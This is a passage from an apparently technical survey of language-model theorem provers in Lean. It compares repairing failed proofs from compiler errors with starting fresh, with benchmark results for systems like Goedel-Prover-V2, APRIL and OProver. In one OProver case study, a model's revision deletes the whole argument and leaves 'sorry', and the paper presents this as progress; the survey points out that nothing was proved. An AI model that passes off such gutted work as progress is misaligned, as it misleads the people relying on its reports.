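Li and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to the last round of training, but their figures support this only for PutnamBench, where search added 14 solved problems and training added another 17. On MathOlympiadBench, search accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain, and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, it accounted for all of it.

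This is some of the best evidence that repair can beat fresh attempts without new training, but it may not apply to other frozen models, because Goedel had already been trained to correct its own proofs.

Repair was also cheaper here than in Li and Li's experiments, where the prompts included a long history. With 256 attempts on PutnamBench, the original Goedel model making fresh attempts solved 41 problems using 979 million tokens, while the trained model with random search solved 104 using 986 million. The trained model read nearly ten times as much input but wrote about half as much output, so it would cost less at usual token prices. Some of the reduction in output may come from training rather than repair. On miniF2F, the trained model used twice as many tokens as the original to solve the same share of problems.

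The value of repair also depended on how hard the problem was. Li and colleagues called a miniF2F problem "hard" if the original model failed to solve it in 64 attempts and "medium" if it needed between 5 and 64. Of the 38 problems that were hard for Goedel, the trained model solved four with fresh attempts, five by always repairing, seven with random search and ten with the value function. Of the 26 medium problems, it solved 20 with fresh attempts but only 16 by always repairing. The numbers are small, but they are what the cost rule predicts, since repair helps more where fresh attempts rarely succeed.

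### Prover Agent: how many drafts to make first

Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when to switch from fresh attempts to repair in *Prover Agent*. In their system, a general model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a specialized prover uses it to write a Lean proof. If all the initial drafts fail, the system picks the one with the fewest Lean errors and repairs it over many rounds. Each repair prompt includes the previous proof and its error messages, with the location of each error.

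One experiment on miniF2F tested repair after different numbers of drafts. When repair started after 1 or 10 drafts, its success rate after 100 rounds was still well below that of fresh attempts. When it started after 50 or 100 drafts, repair did better than fresh attempts, which had stopped improving at around 80 attempts.

Repair improved the results modestly. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 50 drafts solved 79.9% of the 244 problems, and up to 50 rounds of repair raised this to 82.0%, or about five more problems. With Goedel-Prover-V2, repair raised the rate from 84.4% to 85.7%, or about three more problems.

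Generating more drafts affects the choice between repairing and starting again in two ways. The system can pick a better draft to repair, and after 50 drafts the chosen one usually had only one or two errors. The problems still unsolved are also mostly ones on which fresh attempts rarely succeed. The experiment cannot separate these effects. One way to separate them would be to repair a randomly chosen draft out of the 50 and compare the results.

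Baba and colleagues found the number of errors useful for choosing a draft, although it is generally a poor measure of progress. They acknowledge that a single error can hide a difficult mathematical gap.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, compare revising a solution with starting again on one problem, B4 from the 2025 Putnam competition. Their agent uses Gemini 3 Pro to write a solution in ordinary language before attempting the Lean proof. In one version, Gemini checked each solution and revised it in response to the criticism, while in the other it wrote a new solution each time. The agent completed the Lean proof after 5 rounds with revision but not within 10 rounds with independent solutions.

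This is a single case, and the feedback came from a language model rather than from Lean. If each round had a 10% chance of success in either version, ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time.

### Choosing which failed proof to repair

A loop that always repairs the latest proof can lose a better one that it found earlier. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, studied this problem on theorems from seven real Lean projects. Proofs in such projects often depend on definitions and lemmas from earlier in the same file, so a failed proof may still contain the right local lemma. Their system first tries a few automatic tactics, then works as follows:

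1. GPT-5-mini, a general model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B each write a proof.
2. If both fail, GPT-5-mini compares the proofs and their errors, and keeps the more promising one.
3. GPT-5-mini repairs the proof it kept. If the repair fails too, it compares the two versions and keeps the better one.
4. After a set number of rejected repairs in a row, both models make fresh attempts, and the search continues from the better result.

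Liu, Yu and He tested how much the starting proof matters by running five separate repair chains from each of ten failed proofs of one theorem, with up to 32 rounds per chain. Some starting proofs usually led to a correct proof within a few rounds, while two rarely did. Across nine theorems from Mathlib, the number of rounds varied more between starting proofs (an average standard deviation of 3.4 rounds) than between chains from the same proof (2.4). Since chance also affects the result, one failed chain is weak evidence that its starting proof was bad.

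Even in successful runs, GPT-5-mini judged about half of the repairs to be worse than the proof they revised. In 39.5% of the successes that came directly after a comparison, it had chosen the older proof over the latest repair. A loop that always continued from the latest version would have discarded the older proofs that led to these successes.

With at most 32 model calls per theorem on average, the system's success rate was 12.8 percentage points above the average of the two models' pass@32 scores, and it used 21.9% fewer calls. That average is a weak baseline for a system that uses both models. Taking fresh attempts from both models did better than using either alone, but its success rate levelled off at 50% on one project, Carleson. With its automatic tactics turned off, the system reached 52% on that project.

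The comparisons contributed only part of the gain. When Liu, Yu and He replaced GPT-5-mini's choices with random ones, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 57.2%, at almost the same cost. They also tested an agent that had the same models and tools but could decide whether to make a fresh attempt or repair any earlier proof. It did worse than the fixed procedure on all seven projects, so leaving the decision to the model may not be best.

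Repair methods are easier to compare on a common set of failed proofs. *ProofRepairBench* provides 127 difficult repair problems in Lean and uses them to compare several language models and repair strategies. Such a comparison also needs fresh attempts at the same theorems to show when repair is worthwhile, since even the best repair strategy may be worse than starting again.

### Signs that a repair chain has stalled

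Repeated text is the easiest sign of a stalled repair to detect. If a new proof matches a rejected one apart from comments and spacing, Lean will almost certainly reject it too, so the software doesn't need to run Lean on it. In Li and Li's experiments, this check could have ended many of Qwen's long repair runs early.

An error that keeps returning is another warning. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly hit Lean's heartbeat limit, which caps computation, during a long formalization. The agent first raised the limit, and over several days moved it up and down between 200,000 and 12.8 million. The paper's lesson is that a proof that takes too much computation to check usually needs to be split into smaller parts.

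The software should compare the goals as well as the error messages before and after a repair. The message "unsolved goals" may appear again after a successful repair because Lean is now reporting another case. If the goal is also the same, the repair has probably achieved nothing.

A repair may also damage parts of the proof that had worked. The total number of errors can rise even after a correct repair, so it is better to check whether the intermediate facts Lean had accepted are still in the proof and still pass. If any are missing or fail, the software can go back to the earlier version without abandoning the whole chain of repairs.

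*From Sorry to QED* (2026) describes a way to prevent such damage. Its system finds the parts of a draft that fail and replaces only those with `sorry`, which leaves the working structure in place. Each gap is a smaller problem, and a model could make fresh attempts at it while keeping the rest of the proof.

It is less clear how many failed repairs to allow before starting again. Liu, Yu and He tested five limits between one-twelfth and one-half of the maximum number of rounds. From the lowest limit to the highest, the success rates were 48%, 56%, 60%, 54% and 60%. These results suggest that restarting very early is a mistake, but they are too uneven to identify a best limit.

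Starting again won't help if the model lacks information it needs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a long formalization that stalled when the agent that revised the proof plan could not see the original mathematical proof. The developers intervened twice to realign the plan with that proof, then restarted from scratch. They also changed the system so that the agent could read the original proof. Without that access, the new run could have stalled in the same way.

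## Training models to repair from error messages

Proof libraries contain very little about how people fix mistakes. Someone writing a Lean proof makes errors, reads Lean's messages and revises the proof many times, but only the final version goes into Mathlib. Wang and colleagues point out that most public collections of machine-written proofs have the same gap. A model trained on them sees many correct proofs and few failed ones, so it may learn to write proofs without learning how to respond to an error message.

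Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, found signs of this in three models they tested on miniF2F. Each model had either eight independent attempts at a problem or eight turns in one conversation, where it could see its earlier attempts and Lean's errors.

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet**, a large general model, solved few problems overall but considerably more with eight turns than with eight independent attempts.
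- **DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B**, a specialized prover, solved many problems on its first turn and hardly any more after that. When it received an error message, it often wrote incoherent text instead of valid Lean.
- **Qwen3-8B**, a small general model, did poorly both ways and was slightly better with independent attempts.

Gupta and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-Prover's failure to its training, which consisted mainly of single-turn examples. The same model gained nothing from error messages in Li and Li's controlled tests. But the model's incoherent output suggests that the conversation format alone was enough to confuse it. Claude may have benefited from seeing its earlier attempts, so its gain is also hard to attribute to the error messages.

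Training a model to repair proofs requires examples that each contain a failed proof, its error message and a better proof. Researchers have produced these by pairing a model's failures with existing proofs, by deliberately breaking correct proofs, and by recording a model's own repairs.

### Baldur: pairing failures with human proofs

In 2023, First and colleagues used existing human proofs to train Baldur's repair model for Isabelle. They ran their proof-writing model once on every theorem in its training set and kept the proofs that Isabelle rejected. Each rejected proof became a training example, with the human proof as the correct answer.

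This method does not require anyone to repair the failed proofs, but the human proof may take a completely different approach from the failed one. The model may then learn to write a new proof instead of fixing the old one. Isabelle reports only the first error, which is usually in the first few lines, so the model gets little practice with later mistakes. First and colleagues suggest giving the model the opening lines of a human proof and having it write the rest, which would produce failures further into the proof.

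They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Baldur on 6,336 theorems:

| Method | 16 proofs per theorem | 64 proofs per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| Fresh attempts, then repair with error messages | 36.3% | – |
| Fresh attempts, with the preceding text of the file in the prompt | 40.9% | 47.5% |

The repair system made eight fresh attempts and up to eight repairs, so it generated no more proofs than the system that made 16 fresh attempts. Its success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about 95 theorems. Adding the preceding text of the file raised the success rate four times as much as repair did.

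First and colleagues also trained a second repair model on the same information except the error messages. It proved some additional theorems, but no more than fresh attempts did with the same amount of computation. They show this result only in a graph, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is still unusually direct evidence that the messages mattered, because the second model had been trained to repair proofs without them.

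A second round of repair brought another small gain. One proof attempt followed by one repair solved 24.9% of the theorems. Repairing the failed repair raised this to 26.2%, compared with 25.4% for three fresh attempts.

### APRIL: breaking correct proofs

Wang and colleagues built APRIL, a much larger collection of faulty Lean proofs, by introducing errors into correct proofs of 39,492 theorems and keeping the versions that Lean rejected. This produced 260,125 faulty proofs, each with a known correct version.

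| Method | Change to the correct proof | Faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma swap | Replace one lemma with a similar one from a search engine | 154,870 |
| Tactic swap | Replace one to three tactics with related ones, such as `nlinarith` with `linarith` | 62,150 |
| Line rewrite | Hide one line and have the language model DeepSeek-V3 fill it in | 18,319 |
| Multi-line rewrite | Hide up to half the proof, from some line to the end, and have DeepSeek-V3 finish it | 24,786 |

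The errors in both kinds of rewrite are ones DeepSeek-V3 made while trying to write correct Lean, whereas the swaps are artificial.

Wang and colleagues trained three models on these examples. Each prompt contained the faulty proof, the line with the error, Lean's message and the goal at that point. The models learned to write an explanation of the error, a suggested fix and the corrected proof. Each model then had one attempt to repair each of 1,835 faulty proofs from 200 theorems that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage repaired.

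| Model | All | Lemma swap | Tactic swap | Line rewrite | Multi-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on APRIL | 27.4 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B, trained on APRIL | 31.9 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
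| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, trained on APRIL | 34.6 | 36.8 | 41.7 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26.8 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 32.6 |

The overall scores rose sharply, but nearly all of the two specialized provers' improvement was on the artificial errors. These percentages imply that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B repaired about 217 of the 1,491 swaps before training and 568 afterwards. It repaired about 68 of the 344 rewrites before training and 67 afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter version, which was not trained on APRIL, repaired about 104 of the rewrites, more than any of the smaller models that were.

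Wang and colleagues' discussion gives 13.5% as the highest score on line rewrites, which contradicts their table. The table is probably right, because its scores for the four kinds of error are consistent with its overall scores, but line rewrites are a weak point according to both.

Swaps may be easier to repair than line rewrites because a model can learn to reverse them, for example by trying `nlinarith` wherever `linarith` fails, but a badly written line may depend on a mistaken idea. The training data also contained far fewer rewrites than swaps. When Wang and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on line rewrites alone, without explanations, it repaired 25.5% of them, so more focused practice may help a little.

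They also tried to create more realistic errors. When they prompted a model to add an "interesting" error to a correct proof, it kept making the same few superficial changes. Translating proofs into Rocq and back changed them too much, and translating them into Lean 3 and back often left them correct.

The APRIL paper also describes an attempt to collect natural failures from a small Kimina model and have Goedel-Prover-V2-8B repair them. Goedel usually wrote a new proof from scratch, so the results were rejected as training examples. Every faulty proof in APRIL has a similar correct proof, but a model's own failed proof may not, so a high score on APRIL doesn't show that a model can repair its own failures.

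### What the explanations contributed

Learning to explain errors made the models slightly worse at repairing them. Qwen3-4B repaired 27.4% of the test proofs when its training included explanations and 31.2% when it didn't. Removing the explanations also raised Goedel-Prover-V2-8B from 34.6% to 36.7% and Kimina-Prover-8B from 31.9% to 36.9%.

The explanations may still be useful to another model. DeepSeek repaired 4% of the faulty proofs with explanations from the original Qwen3-4B and 29% with explanations from the trained version. However, the trained model's explanations may have included the answer, since the suggested fixes for lemma swaps in its training data began by naming the wrong lemma and the right one.

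Wang and colleagues did not train or test any version without Lean's error messages. Their results show that the models became better at repairing this kind of proof, but not that they used the messages to do so. A model might learn to recognize an out-of-place lemma from the proof alone.

### Training on several turns

Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on both natural and artificial failures. They began with about 120,000 correct proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and turned many of them into sequences in which the model first writes an outline with `sorry` in place of the harder steps, then fills in the gaps over the following turns.

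They then added about 27,000 examples of repair:

- About 13,000 paired a failed proof from Goedel-Prover-V2 with a correct proof of the same theorem.
- About 2,000 paired a faulty outline with a correct sequence.
- About 12,000 came from a large Qwen model, which inserted errors into the newly written tactics of a correct sequence. Lean confirmed that each change caused an error and supplied the message.

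The large Qwen model also wrote reasoning for each example that went from the error message to the fix.

For example, the trained model proved that if √(19 + 3y) = 7, then y = 10. It first wrote an outline with three intermediate facts, and Lean confirmed that only the gaps remained. The model then filled them in using a lemma that does not exist, `Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff`. Lean reported an unknown constant and, at the same place, a failed rewrite. The model replaced the name with `Real.sq_sqrt`, which does exist, and kept nearly all of the rest of the proof.

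These are the results on miniF2F with up to eight turns per problem:

| Model and prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 6% |
| Trained on whole proofs | 38.9% |
| Trained on sequences and repairs | 50.4% |
| Trained on sequences and repairs, with only the latest attempt and its feedback in the prompt | 58.6% |

The last increase of 8.2 points involved no further training. Gupta and colleagues changed only the prompt, so that it included just the latest attempt instead of the whole conversation. This result supports the same choice in *OProver*.

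The model trained on whole proofs did better with eight independent attempts than with eight turns. After training on sequences and repairs, eight turns worked better. With 32 generated proofs per problem, four conversations of eight turns solved 68.9% of the problems, significantly more than 32 independent attempts by the same model. But the training had taught this model to begin with an outline, which puts it at a disadvantage when it must write a complete proof in one turn.

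Some of the later successes also came from filling gaps rather than correcting errors. Gupta and colleagues counted these separately and found that the model fixed substantially more real errors after training on the repair examples. They did not train another copy of the model for the same extra time without those examples, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training itself.

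### Goedel-Prover-V2: rewarding successful corrections

A model can also learn from the outcome of its own repairs. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on complete proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They used these models and the largest DeepSeek prover to produce examples of self-correction, then trained on those too.

Lin and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Half of the prompts contained only a theorem, and the other half also contained a failed attempt and its error message. For each prompt, the model wrote eight proofs, and Lean checked them. The training made the model more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. They left out prompts on which every attempt failed or more than three-quarters succeeded.

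The reinforcement learning covered only the first correction of a proof. Lin and colleagues had explored training on whole conversations, but found the engineering difficult and the benefit unproven. In the main tests, though, the model corrected a proof up to twice.

With corrections, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 57 problems on PutnamBench instead of 43, with 32 attempts at each problem. On miniF2F, both models gained about two percentage points. An attempt with two corrections can contain three proofs, so 32 such attempts produce up to 96 proofs. The fairer comparison is with a larger number of fresh attempts:

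| Model | 32 fresh attempts | 128 fresh attempts | 32 attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 84.6% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 90.5% | 90.4% |

The corrections therefore did about as well as fresh attempts for the same number of proofs, and they look somewhat better for the same number of tokens. A fresh attempt could use up to 30,000 tokens, and an attempt with both corrections up to 40,000. At these limits, 32 attempts with corrections use about as many tokens as 43 fresh ones, and even 64 fresh attempts by the larger model solved only 89.8%.

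Allowing more corrections gave a clearer advantage. Lin and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens and allowed up to five corrections per attempt, so 32 attempts produced at most 192 proofs. The success rate averaged 92.7%, compared with 91.0% for 256 fresh attempts by the larger model and 92.2% for 8,192. The 1.7-point lead over 256 fresh attempts is about four problems.

In this longer test, they also removed the error messages and left the rest of the prompt in place. They report that performance fell significantly, but that it fell only slightly when they instead removed the model's earlier reasoning. This suggests that the model relied on the messages. But it had always received them in training, so some of the drop may have come from the prompt being unfamiliar without them. Testing the model with wrong messages in the usual format would help separate these effects.

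### OProver: learning from its own repairs

*OProver* repeatedly has a model attempt theorems over several rounds, then trains it on the results. Each prompt contains the last failed proof, its feedback, and similar verified proofs from a database. The first stage of training uses examples of revisions, of which the full collection contains about 280,000. The model learns to predict only the revised proof, not the failed proof or the feedback.

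These examples come from attempts that eventually succeeded, but each step of a longer attempt becomes its own example, so some of the revised proofs also fail. Filtering removes revisions that changed fewer than three tokens, which should discourage the model from copying its failed proof. It also removes examples with more than 8,000 tokens of feedback, because most of that feedback is repetition.

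One of the paper's case studies shows that a revision can remove an error without making progress. On a 1963 Putnam problem, the model tried to derive a contradiction and misused the tactic `decide`, which caused a type mismatch. Its revision deleted the whole argument and left `sorry`. The paper presents this as restoring a usable starting point, but the model had not proved anything.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on theorems that the model proves in only some of its attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model has up to four rounds per attempt and the 32-billion-parameter model up to two. The model receives a reward of 0.8 for a proof that Lean accepts, plus 0.2 for correct formatting, and nothing for a rejected proof. A proof accepted in the first round brings the same reward as a successful repair, so this stage rewards better proving as well as better use of feedback.

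Over the full training, the larger model's success rate on miniF2F rose from 84.7% to 93.3%. *OProver* also reports an ablation of compiler feedback, with 32 attempts per problem:

| 32-billion-parameter model | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rounds, with feedback | 93.3% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| First round only | 88.4% | 25.8% | 7.0% |

The version without feedback stops after the first round, so it also writes far fewer proofs. The drop reflects the loss of both the feedback and the additional attempts. No version runs for the same number of rounds without the error messages.

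Another experiment held the total number of proofs fixed and varied the number of rounds per attempt. On four of the five benchmarks, success rose with the number of rounds up to 16, the most tested, for all but the smallest totals. On PutnamBench, the hardest benchmark, eight rounds worked best. With 256 proofs per problem, the larger model solved 11.3% of problems with eight rounds and 10.7% with 16, a difference of about four problems.

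This is good evidence that, for a fixed number of proof attempts, a model trained for repair does better when some of those attempts revise earlier ones. It doesn't show whether the same holds for a fixed amount of compute, since repair prompts are longer.

### Separating better repair from better proving

A model that scores higher on repair after training may have learned to use error messages, or it may have learned to edit failed proofs without relying much on them. It may also have become better at proving theorems in general, since most repair examples end with a correct proof.

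A controlled training experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same theorems, failed proofs and target proofs, for the same number of steps. One copy would receive the true error messages, and the other would receive matched wrong messages. Researchers would then test both copies on new theorems, having them make fresh attempts and repairs with true messages and with wrong ones.

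- If training mainly improved general proving, both copies would improve about as much at fresh attempts as at repair.
- If it mainly taught editing, both copies would improve more at repair than at fresh attempts, by similar amounts.
- If it taught the use of messages, the copy trained on true messages would repair more proofs than the other copy, and would lose this advantage when it received wrong messages.

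Baldur comes closest to this control. First and colleagues trained one repair model with error messages and one without, but they did not test wrong messages, and their models have little in common with current provers. *Compile to Compress* used a different control, a model trained further on correct proofs alone. This helps rule out the explanation that the gains come from better proving, but it cannot show whether they come from learning to edit proofs or from using the messages.

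Measuring how much a model edits also requires a baseline. A repair may share text with the failed proof because the model tends to write the same lines for that theorem. Li and Li therefore recommend comparing the rate of copying with and without the failed proof in the prompt.
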